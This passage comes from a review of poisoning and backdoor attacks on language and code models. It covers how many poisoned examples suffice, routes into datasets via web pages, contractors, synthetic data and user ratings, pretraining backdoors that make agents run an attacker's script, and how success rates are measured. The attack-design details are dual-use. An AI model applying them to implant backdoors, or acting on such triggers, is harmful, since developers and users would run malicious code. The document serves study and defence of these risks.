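The stranger has to submit the examples to Brindle without knowing whether Brindle will use LoRA, how large its batches will be, or when it will stop training.

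### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of examples an attacker needs to poison may hardly grow with the size of the dataset. If an attack instead needed a fixed share of the data, larger datasets would be safer, because an attacker who needed 1% would have to write 50 examples in a dataset of 5,000 but 5,000 in a dataset of 500,000.

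In their largest experiment, the team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more data, as developers normally do. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

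The fine-tuning experiments are closer to a data contributor's position. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the number of poisoned examples and, separately, increased the ordinary instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, and the increase in ordinary data made little difference. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

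The conclusion about fine-tuning depends on the order of the data. It applies when poisoned examples are scattered at random, which is also what a contributor should expect. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues also added one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. The model therefore had matching examples of correct behaviour, which a real dataset might lack.

A near-constant number favours the attacker as datasets grow. There are more places to insert an example, while the amount of work stays the same. It also makes spot checks less useful. If a share p of the examples is poisoned and a reviewer reads k of them at random, the chance of missing every poisoned one is about

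(1 − p)^k.

Suppose that 50 poisoned examples are enough regardless of the size of the dataset, and that Brindle's engineers read 500 examples. In a dataset of 5,000, p is 1%, and they have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. In a dataset of 500,000, p is 0.01%, and the chance is about 95%. (This assumes that the engineers would recognise a poisoned example when they saw one.)

Results from code models support the importance of the number, but only up to a point.

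| Study and model | Poisoned examples | All training examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues, 350M model | 160 | 80,000 | 41.9% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, 350M model | 160 | 160,000 | 36.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, CodeT5 | 20 | 100,000–300,000 | Over 70% |
| Wang and colleagues, CodeT5 | 20 | 454,451 | 2.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, PLBART | 20 | 100,000–300,000 | 0% |

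(Aghakhani and colleagues allowed ten attempts per test case, and their rows are for visibly insecure examples. The rows for Wang and colleagues are for their simplest trigger.)

When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data, the attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points. When they tripled it for one flaw, the best rate fell from 80% to 77.5%. The share of poisoned data also doesn't easily explain a result from the summariser study. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the backdoor failed with one poisoned example in a dataset of 10,000, but worked in CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with 20 poisoned examples in a dataset of 200,000.

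Wang and colleagues also say that 20 poisoned examples out of 454,451, or 0.004%, were enough to implant a backdoor. This is true in that some backdoored outputs appeared, but success rates across two models and three types of trigger ranged from zero to 14.1%, and four of the six rates were above zero but below 3%. They did not try PLBART on the full dataset because 20 poisoned examples had already failed on the smaller ones. The paper's much higher success rates, such as over 80%, are for datasets of up to 300,000 examples.

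The collapse between 300,000 and 454,451 examples suggests that enough clean data can cancel the effect of a very small number of poisoned examples. It could also be partly chance, because individual training runs seem to vary a great deal. One type of trigger worked only 10% of the time on CodeT5 with 250,000 examples, although it usually worked more than half the time with datasets of similar size.

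### Clean data can also strengthen an attack

Sometimes more clean data makes poisoned examples more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a harmless habit, answering in German. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, kept answering in English. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the fine-tuning data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

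Clarke and colleagues explain this by what the model has to work out. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which one goes with the habit. The ordinary lists have the same task without the name or the habit, which leaves the name as the likely cause. The team illustrates the idea with a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the habit when the trigger is present is

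L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how much evidence the model needs before it links the habit to the task or to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, but L is only 3% when the same clean data is combined with 50 poisoned examples.

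The formula therefore accounts for both a minimum number of poisoned examples and a benefit from clean ones. In the real experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the minimum for Qwen3-8B was about 500, much higher than the counts in the summariser study. The formula does not explain why more clean data weakened the effect again when the poisoned share became very small, or why one model learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

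Most of these experiments used two small general models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and none tested a backdoor in generated code. If the effect carries over to generated code, fine-tuning a test model on purchased data alone would not reliably reveal an attack. A company might test 5,000 examples from an outside supplier this way, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor when it mixed them with its own data.

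### From small experiments to real systems

Many of these studies test behaviours that are easy to learn, such as writing gibberish or repeating a fixed sentence. Inserting a working flaw into an unfamiliar program is harder to learn. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent, might need more data. However, Boisvert and colleagues needed only a small number of poisoned sessions to make an agent leak private data more than 80% of the time.

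The evidence is also limited by model size. The largest model of known size that was successfully attacked through data alone had 32 billion parameters, while the open checkpoint behind Cursor's Composer 2 has about a trillion. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and attack success across their 12 models. Aghakhani and colleagues found their attacks slightly less successful on a model with 2.7 billion parameters than on one with 350 million. Neither result shows that large models are safe, and any extrapolation from them to a model 30 or more times larger is a guess.

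Further training after fine-tuning may also remove a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, backdoors from pretraining did not survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Poisoned data used in the last round of fine-tuning avoids this problem, but an attacker who only contributes data can't choose which round uses it.

### How would the examples get into the dataset?

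A public dataset built from code repositories is the easiest route to study. Wang and colleagues found that half of the projects in the Java part of CodeSearchNet, the dataset they used, supplied at least 20 functions each. A single accepted project could therefore contain as many poisoned examples as their experiments used. But the attacker would have to control the project, poison nearly all of its functions if it were of typical size, and hope that the dataset's makers selected it.

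Publishing a tampered copy of a whole dataset would give the attacker complete control of the poisoning rate. Wang and colleagues consider this less practical because most developers use datasets from a few well-known institutions. This is consistent with the download figures in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), where 72.8% of 2,406 datasets had been downloaded no more than ten times. An unknown attacker would do better to add 50 poisoned examples to a popular dataset that accepts outside contributions than to publish 5,000 in a new one.

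Poor records would make such an attack hard to trace. Of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined, only 7.1% listed their training datasets in the site's standard metadata. In a sample of 3,338 datasets, 34.7% had no README, the file that normally explains what a dataset contains. If someone discovered that Brindle's dataset was poisoned, they would often have no public way to find the other models trained on it. These figures don't measure how carefully people screen the examples themselves, since a developer may check a dataset thoroughly without listing it.

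Outside contractors have a more direct route, because developers pay them to write fine-tuning data. One dishonest contractor could supply dozens or hundreds of examples without making a project popular or waiting for anyone to collect it. Souly and colleagues mention this possibility but note that its feasibility is less well studied than that of poisoning through the public web. Companies have an obvious reason to check whether contractors' answers are correct, and those checks would catch careless sabotage but might miss an example that gives a good answer and teaches a bad habit.

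Developers also use other models to write training data, so a poisoned model could pass its poison to models trained on its output. With existing attacks, this seems to happen rarely. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that data generated by poisoned models was mostly clean, because the prompts used to generate it seldom touched the poisoned subject. The paper also proposes an attack designed to spread this way, so the protection may not last. Sun and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a bias planted with as few as 25 examples grew stronger as one model was used to train another. The prompts may explain the difference. If a model has been poisoned to write bad date functions, a developer who asks it for date functions will collect them, but one who asks for something else probably won't.

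The German number lists show that machine-generated data can also carry a habit in a less obvious way. A reviewer could have read all 5,000 lists without finding a word of German. Earlier research suggests that this kind of transfer requires both models to start from the same base model. Brindle could easily meet that condition if it took instruction data from someone who had generated it with the same open checkpoint.

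## What if the attacker cannot reach the fine-tuning data directly?

An attacker with less access than a data contributor depends on the developer to pick up the harmful material. One such attacker publishes text on the open web and hopes that it ends up in a pretraining collection. Another is an ordinary user who rates a model's answers, in case the provider trains on the ratings. (The environment attacker in *Malice in Agentland*, who planted instructions for a teacher model to read, is in a similar position.)

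### A backdoor from web text

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could give a command-line agent a backdoor that lasts through all its later training. When the trigger appears, the agent is supposed to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

The attacker in this October 2026 study can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the text. They don't know the model's design, the rest of the data or the training settings. They also don't know which standing instructions, tools or message format the finished agent will use. The paper's one large assumption in the attacker's favour is that the documents enter the pretraining data, at random positions.

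The team trained three models from scratch using Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. At the 0.1% rate, about 100 million of those tokens were poisoned, spread across roughly 500,000 documents. The team then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, through fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, a round of training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

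The study's triggers were either a rare string, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads, or ordinary text, which can appear in the victim's own request.

| Model and trigger | At least one of 32 answers harmful | A single answer harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, ordinary text | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B, ordinary text | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4B, ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6B, rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
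| 1.7B, rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B, rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

(All figures are for the finished agents at the 0.1% rate, averaged over three training runs.)

Hu and colleagues report a headline success rate of about 92%, counting a request as a success if any of 32 answers contains the harmful command. They justify this by arguing that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a single answer, the rate is about half. They searched the answers for the command without running it, but a second model judged that 98.5% of the commands issued after the ordinary-text trigger would have worked as written.

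The ordinary-text tests may also have favoured the attacker. They consisted of requests to set something up, and the paper's printed example asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script looks like a reasonable response. The team excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string tests, so the difference in requests may explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The results also depend heavily on how the team wrote the poisoned documents. With a second style of document, the 4B model's result fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

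Without a trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command when asked 300 general command-line questions. They issued it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string tasks with the string removed. Neither set contained setup requests, so the tests don't show how often the ordinary-text backdoor would misfire on those. The poisoned models also matched clean ones on standard benchmarks, so those scores gave no sign of the poisoning.

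### How little poison is enough?

According to the paper's abstract, the attack on the 4B model has a success rate of roughly 92% at a 0.1% poisoning rate and stays above zero at 0.0005%, but these results come from different triggers. The lower-rate experiment used the rare string, which had a success rate of 20.0% at 0.1% in the same series of runs. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command at least once for 1.4% of requests and in 0.07% of single answers. With 50,000 documents, it issued the command at least once for only 0.8% of requests. Each rate had only one training run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to chance.

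The team also trained five models with 250 poisoned documents each, covering both triggers, and none of the finished agents issued the command. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their gibberish backdoor, but they measured it after pretraining, and an agent's backdoor has to persist through several more training stages.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

The attack's average success rate rose with model size for both triggers, which Hu and colleagues consider a warning about much larger commercial models. However, they tested only three small model sizes, and results varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 1.7B model's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs.

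*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite pattern for poison that has no trigger. The experiments trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model's preference shifted by 18.6 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 points after clean fine-tuning. For the largest model, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

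The trigger may explain the difference. Clean training examples seldom contain it, so training on them may do little to remove the model's response to it, whereas a general preference can affect many ordinary answers. That explanation is untested, and the two studies also differ in what they measured and how they fine-tuned. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that later clean training can even help the attacker when poisoned fine-tuning data has left a dormant backdoor.

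### Would a developer collect the pages?

Hu and colleagues did not test whether their documents would reach a training dataset. Like Souly and colleagues, they cite earlier research by Nicholas Carlini and others for the claim that outsiders can put text in one. That research found that two large datasets still pointed to expired web addresses, and that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either dataset by buying about $60 worth of those addresses. A new crawl is a less predictable target because nobody knows in advance what it will contain.

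The propaganda study tested this step more directly, by simulation. The researchers took archived pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing reader comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters behind Olmo 3, an open model. Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

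= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The last factor is small mainly because the filters discard most pages of any kind. They kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted comments. In *Olmo 3* (2025), rule-based filters alone cut the pool of web documents from 252.6 billion to 38.7 billion.

An attacker who wants n documents in the collection would have to try about n/p pages, where p is the chance of inclusion. If p is 0.13%, that is about 190,000 pages for 250 documents and 1.9 million for 2,500. The 500,000 documents used for the 92.7% result would take about 380 million pages. These figures are rough because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents in the agent study were longer.

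The 0.13% estimate may be too high for real websites, because the team posted nothing on live sites and so left out some of the moderation and spam protection that a real campaign would face. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Some developers, such as Alibaba's Qwen team, also have a language model rewrite web pages. When the researchers tried this with GPT-4o-mini, 65.3% of planted claims survived, but a trigger string survived in only 6.7% of documents.

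Opponents of AI already run tools that feed web crawlers endless nonsense or deliberately faulty text and code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl for the output of these tools and found 564 distinct documents from three websites, captured in the first half of 2026. Only 14 came from a service meant to poison training data, and the rest came from tools that waste crawlers' time.

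The team searched part of FineWeb, the same collection that Hu and colleagues used, to see whether such pages reach training collections. Common Crawl had captured 36 nonsense pages from one of the websites in the relevant period, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. Outsiders can therefore get material into a real training collection, though this page contained meaningless text and no backdoor.

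Filters for code may be easier to pass. In a sample of code from the poisoning service, 66.5% of the documents contained errors such as broken logic or misused functions. The public filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filters check the form of code, not its correctness. However, they assumed that someone would upload the faulty code to a repository, which is where StarCoder2's training code comes from. They did not train a model on any of this material or test a company's private filters.

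### Scam addresses in generated code

Criminals may already have influenced code models through public text. In November 2024, a user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code from ChatGPT that sent his private key to a scam website. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scammers had spread documentation for their service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other developer sites.

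To find out how common this was, the researchers collected known scam pages, had language models write programming requests based on them, and gave the requests to four widely used models. About 4.2% of the resulting programs contained a malicious web address. The researchers infer that the models learned from scam material in their training data.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from the models' output, not their training data. Some of the requests named a scam address, which a model could have copied. A model might also make up a likely-sounding address that a scammer happens to own. The 4.2% rate is not an estimate for everyday programming, because the requests came from scam pages. The reported rates for seven newer models, 12.9% to 47.3%, come from a stress test made up of requests that had already fooled all four original models.

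### An ordinary user who rates answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, July 2025) studied an attacker who can only send prompts and rate the model's answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives the answer they want, then gives that answer a thumbs up. The study assumes that the provider later trains on these ratings, along with those of honest users.

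In the code test, the attacker wanted the model to write code that switches off a check that a web connection is secure. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to a secure and an insecure answer. After training on the ratings, the model gave the insecure answer the higher probability 53% of the time, up from 0–3%. This is a large change, but it doesn't show that the model would write insecure code in 53% of its programs, because the test only compared two given answers.

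The number of ratings behind this result is unclear. In the July 2025 version, the text gives 5,000 training samples with 40% poisoned, but a figure caption gives 2,000 with 10% poisoned. The attacker would have needed 2,000 ratings in the first case and 200 in the second.

A later revision of the paper added open-ended prompts, where the model writes its own answer, and reports the insecure pattern in 60% of solutions when 200 of the 2,000 samples were poisoned. The paper's sample request names the same web service as its sample poisoned prompt, so this result is evidence about a narrow kind of task.

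The attack had a much weaker effect on open-ended answers when the attacker wanted to plant false facts. In two-option tests, the model chose claims about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, but with training sets of up to 5,000 samples, these claims did not carry over to its own writing. In a preliminary experiment where 5,000 of the 10,000 samples were poisoned, they appeared in 16% of answers. Hilel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do, such as skipping a security check, is easier than teaching it something new.

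Adding more honest ratings gave only limited protection. In a test with false financial news, a model trained on 1,000 poisoned samples and 2,000 ordinary ones preferred the false headline 85% of the time. With 10,000 ordinary samples, it still did so 73% of the time, compared with about 30% for unpoisoned models.

A provider may train on only a fraction of the ratings it receives. If the stranger from the Brindle example rated 2,000 answers and the provider used one rating in 50, about 40 would reach the training data. The provider might also discard hundreds of similar ratings from one account. The study used public preference data in place of honest users' ratings and did not test how a commercial provider selects or screens ratings.

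### Less certainty, wider reach

A data contributor whose examples are in a dataset knows that anyone who trains on the whole dataset will use them, but a web publisher or a user who rates answers can't be sure their input will be used. None of the three controls any clean training that follows. The effect of web text has to persist through every stage after pretraining, while fine-tuning examples and ratings usually enter later, so less training follows them.

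The weaker attackers can, however, reach more people. The stranger's 50 examples affect only those who train on that dataset. A web page could enter several developers' collections and affect every model built on their checkpoints, including one that Brindle downloads. Ratings affect only one provider's model, but that model may have millions of users, none of whom chose the attacker's data.

The experiments cover some links in these chains much better than others.

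| Link | Text on the open web | Ratings from a user |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can supply the material | Simulated with comments on archived pages | Tested, as models often gave the answer the attacker wanted |
| The material enters the training data | Assumed by Hu and colleagues, estimated at 0.13% for comments, and observed for one nonsense page | Assumed |
| The model learns the behaviour | Tested on models of up to 4 billion parameters | Tested on models of about 7 billion parameters |
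| The behaviour survives later clean training | Tested, with conflicting effects of model size | Not tested |
| The behaviour appears in real use | Tested only on prompts written for the experiments, by a language model or by the researchers | Tested only on two-option and open-ended prompts |

Nobody has traced poisoned text from a live website, through a developer's crawler and filters, to a harmful command from a finished agent. The 0.13% and 92.7% figures come from different kinds of text, so multiplying them would not give a real attack's chance of success.

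## Can attack success rates from different threat models be compared?

Three attacks on code models have similar headline figures, but the figures can't be used to rank the attacks because they measure different things. A single answer from the CodeLlama model that Hossen and colleagues backdoored had an 86.3% chance of being judged malicious by GPT-3.5. With the pretraining backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested, at least one of 32 answers contained the attacker's command for 92.7% of requests. With one backdoor in *Kerkoporta*, the harmful command took effect in 94.8% of the runs where the agent came across the trigger.

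In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are worth comparing and each experiment measures its own quantity accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse, but the same conditions apply to poisoning. Even accurate rates from two poisoning studies may describe attackers with very different levels of access.

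### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Models usually answer with some randomness, so asking the same question several times gives an attack several chances. Hossen and colleagues score this with ASR@k, which they adapted from pass@k, a measure of coding ability. The formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*:

ASR@k = mean over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

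Here n is the number of answers the researchers sample for each problem, c is how many of those count as harmful, and k is the number of attempts the attacker gets. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all harmless, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one is harmful. If 1 answer out of 5 is harmful and k is 2, then 6 of the 10 possible pairs are harmless and the problem scores 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

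A large k can make a weak attack look strong. If each answer has a 7% chance of being harmful and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer among k answers is 1 − 0.93^k. For the same model, this is about 52% when k is 10 and 90% when k is 32.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreaks that scored 89% and 31%. The first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

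Researchers normally sample more than k answers, because scoring a single set of k gives an unstable result. Hossen and colleagues sampled 100. The shortcut of putting the measured share of harmful answers, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives estimates that are too low on average. With 7 harmful answers out of 100, the shortcut gives 90% for sets of 32, while the formula gives 94%.

A reader also cannot work out a paper's ASR@32 from its ASR@1. Suppose one model has a 7% chance of writing harmful code on every problem, and another always writes it on 7 problems out of 100 and never on the rest. Both have an ASR@1 of 7%, but the first model's ASR@10 is 52%, while the second's is still 7%.

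Hu and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command in 10.9% of single answers to requests with the ordinary-text trigger. If every request had carried that same risk, about 97% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 answers. The measured figure was 51.9%, so the attack must have worked far more often on some requests than on others. (Differences between the three training runs also contribute.)

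Temperature matters more when k is large. One model in the pass@k study did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and at 0.8 with 100 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar pattern with harmful requests. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at most temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

A reported success rate can also be the best of many experiments. Sun and colleagues tried 16 versions of their poem attack on each model. On Qwen3-8B, the best version had a success rate of 91.5%, while the average was 46.5%. A model supplier can test all 16 in private and release the most successful, so the maximum is a fair guide to what that attacker could achieve. A data contributor who has to choose a version without testing it should expect something closer to the average.

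### What is the poisoning rate a share of?

Some papers calculate the poisoning rate by dividing the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set, and others divide by the number of clean examples. The two methods give nearly the same rate for the 50 poisoned examples in Brindle's dataset (50/5,000 and 50/4,950 are both about 1%), but their results differ greatly when a large share of the data is poisoned.

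*Kerkoporta* divides by the original clean sessions. It also adds an extra clean session for every poisoned one, which dilutes the poison further. If s is the stated rate and e is the number of extra clean sessions per poisoned one, the poisoned share of the final mixture is

s / (1 + (1 + e)s).

With one extra clean session per poisoned session (e = 1), a stated poisoning rate of 50% means that 25% of the training data is poisoned, and a stated rate of 25% means that about 17% is. For example, at a stated rate of 50%, a training set with 2,400 clean sessions, 1,200 poisoned ones and 1,200 extra clean ones has 4,800 sessions, a quarter of them poisoned.

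The unit differs as well. Hu and colleagues count tokens, while the other studies in this table count examples or sessions.

| Study | Stated rate | Divided by | Share of the final mixture | Number poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% | All pretraining tokens | 0.1% | About 500,000 documents |
| Hossen and colleagues, with a trigger | 0.5% | All fine-tuning examples | 0.5% | 81 examples |
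| Sun and colleagues | 1% | Clean fine-tuning examples | 0.99% | 10 examples |
| *Kerkoporta* | 25% | Clean fine-tuning sessions | About 17% | About 600 sessions |
| *Kerkoporta* | 50% | Clean fine-tuning sessions | 25% | About 1,200 sessions |

The pretraining attack has the smallest share in the table and by far the largest count. The share matters when the concern is a filter that looks for unusual clusters, and the count matters when estimating the attacker's work. The count may also predict success better, as Souly and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues recommend considering both.

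Even the number of poisoned examples doesn't account for repetition. Sun and colleagues made six passes through the data, so they trained their models on each poisoned example six times, whereas the models in the pretraining study were trained on each document once.

### How familiar are the test tasks?

A backdoor often works better on tasks that resemble its training data, as *Kerkoporta* found when it tested on five unfamiliar GitHub projects. At a stated rate of 25%, the 9B model's file-deleting backdoor worked in 100% of the familiar tests but only 49.2% of the unfamiliar ones. One differently trained version of that model leaked commands in 60.9% of the familiar tests and none of the unfamiliar ones. A study that used only familiar tests would have reported the attack on that version as moderately successful.

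Averages over a few unfamiliar projects also depend heavily on which projects are chosen. The file-deleting backdoor in the 4B model, also at 25%, worked in all 20 runs on one project and in none of the 20 on another. Its average over the five projects was 63.4%, but it would have been 79.3% without the project where the backdoor always failed. Running each project more times would not remove this uncertainty.

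"Unfamiliar" can also refer to just one part of the input. Hu and colleagues tested variants of their ordinary-text trigger that were absent from the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the attack on the 4B model succeeded 92.0% of the time with these variants and 92.2% with variants the model had seen, so the model had clearly learned more than a fixed list. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the poisoned documents and the test requests, though from separate lists of topics. Real users' requests might differ from its writing in ways that this test couldn't detect.

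Some studies also leave out runs in which the agent never encounters the trigger. This is reasonable for measuring the backdoor itself, but it overstates how often the whole attack succeeds. For the 94.8% result in *Kerkoporta*, the agent encountered the trigger in 90 of 100 runs, and the attack succeeded in 85 of them, or 85% of all runs. On one project, the agent encountered the trigger in only 11 of 20 runs, even though the researchers chose a task that should lead the agent to it.

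### What counts as a successful attack?

The mildest outcome that these studies count is insecure code, which contains a flaw that someone else still has to find and exploit. The attacker in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* aims for this outcome. Hossen and colleagues looked for malicious code, which does damage as soon as somebody runs it. A model in a coding agent can issue a harmful command that the agent program runs without anyone copying code from an answer.

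A command can still fail after the model issues it. *Kerkoporta* reports both how often the model issued a harmful command and how often the command achieved its intended effect, and the two rates were the same in most of its tests. The exception was the 4B model poisoned at 25% to leak commands, which issued a harmful command in 41.3% of unfamiliar tests but achieved the intended effect in only 32.7%. The gap was widest on one project, where the model issued the command in 7 of 15 runs and got it right in 2. Small errors in the command accounted for the difference.

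Hu and colleagues' 92.7% counts answers that contain the command, so it is an upper limit on how often at least one command would have worked in the same attack and tests. The true rate is probably close to this limit, since a second model judged nearly all the commands usable as written, but the test did not run them on a real computer, where a missing program or a blocked connection might have stopped them.

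Even within one paper, two rates can measure different events. The false-trigger rate in *Kerkoporta* counts every harmful command that the model issues without the trigger, even if the command doesn't work, while the success rate counts only commands that work. That choice is sensible, because a broken command could still alert the user.

### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Researchers use text searches, other models or executed tests to decide whether an attack worked, and each can be wrong. If a is the true share of harmful answers, the rate that a study reports will on average be

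reported rate = T × a + F × (1 − a),

where T is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and F is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one judge can be unfair to two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, half of each system's answers are truly harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The judge tends to flag too much of one system's output and too little of the other's.

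Clean models provide a partial check on how often the judge wrongly flags harmless code. GPT-3.5 flagged 0.5% to 1.2% of single answers from the clean models that Hossen and colleagues trained. If those models never wrote malicious code, a is zero and the reported rate equals F, so the judge wrongly flags about one harmless answer in a hundred. But some of the flagged code may have met the judge's criteria, which include running arbitrary system commands, and someone would have to read the answers to find out.

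This background rate makes small effects hard to interpret. Without the trigger, the backdoored models scored 0.5% to 0.8%, no higher than the clean ones, so those cases may not involve the backdoor. The background rate also grows with the number of attempts. Clean models had an ASR@10 between 3.7% and 8.5%, so an ASR@10 of 8% in a poisoned model might not be unusual.

Running the judge on a clean model's answers can't show how much harmful code the judge misses. If GPT-3.5 caught only nine out of ten harmful answers, CodeLlama's reported 86.3% would mean a true rate of about 96%. Missed cases could also distort comparisons between attacks, because a judge may overlook well-hidden harmful code more often than obvious harmful code.

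A text search avoids these problems when the target is specific enough. In the pretraining study, clean models never produced the attacker's command, which contained an address they had no reason to write. Looser searches are more likely to find matches by chance. Sun and colleagues sometimes counted any word from a category, such as animals, as a match, and an ordinary poem might well mention an animal.

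Running the code gives the most direct evidence. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the OpenAI paper behind the pass@k formula, reported that programs with the wrong behaviour often resembled the reference answer more closely than correct programs did, and it therefore scored programs by running tests. The result of an executed attack still depends on the machine, since a command that fails in a locked-down test environment might work on a developer's laptop.

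### Why does one attack need 0.5% and another more than 10%?

Hossen and colleagues' backdoor worked with 0.5% of the data poisoned, while the *Kerkoporta* backdoors never worked on unfamiliar projects at stated rates of 10% or less. The studies' different denominators don't explain the difference, because a stated 10% in *Kerkoporta* is about 8% of the final mixture, still 16 times Hossen and colleagues' share. The number of poisoned examples doesn't explain it either, because the failed attack used about 240 poisoned sessions and the successful one used 81 examples.

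Many other things differ between the two studies:

| | Hossen and colleagues, Scenario B | *Kerkoporta* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Data contributor | Model supplier |
| Starting models | Code models without instruction tuning | Recent models with extensive further training |
| Task | One answer to a short problem | A session with many steps |
| Place of the trigger | The user's request | Something the agent reads while it works |
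| Required behaviour | Harmful code somewhere in the answer | A working command in the agent program's format |
| Test inputs | 164 hand-written Python problems | Five GitHub projects |
| Evidence of success | GPT-3.5's verdict | The command's effect when run |

Any of these could matter, and some probably work together. The test inputs seem important within *Kerkoporta*, where some attacks at 10% or less succeeded on familiar tasks. But the Python problems also came from a different source than the training data of Hossen and colleagues, so familiarity may not explain the gap between the studies. The two papers can't show which conditions are responsible because neither changes them one at a time.

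A model supplier could also poison just 81 examples, so the attacker's position gives no reason to expect the higher threshold. The need for more poison in *Kerkoporta* therefore reflects its method and setting, not that suppliers are weaker attackers.

*Kerkoporta* makes a better kind of comparison with BadAgent, an older attack on agents. The BadAgent paper reported high success rates with a small amount of poisoned data, but it used different models, tasks and a different command format. *Kerkoporta* adapted the BadAgent method to its own models and tests, using a stated rate of 50%, rather than comparing its results with the published ones. On unfamiliar projects, the adapted attack succeeded 1.0% of the time with the 4B model and never with the 9B model, compared with 94.8% and 84.1% for *Kerkoporta*'s own method. The same team built both versions and may have tuned its own more carefully,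 but both attacks faced the same tests, so the gap is much more informative than one between success rates from two separate papers.

### What should a study report?

"An 86% success rate at 0.5% poisoning" leaves out most of what a reader needs. A fuller version would be that a data contributor poisoned 81 of about 16,400 fine-tuning examples, and that with the trigger in the request, GPT-3.5 judged 86.3% of CodeLlama's single answers malicious, compared with 1.0% for a clean model. To place a result on the matrix of attackers and compare it with others, a reader needs to know:

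- which training data the attacker can add, change or remove, and whether the attacker also controls the training procedure or the weights
- when that control ends, and what training the victim does afterwards
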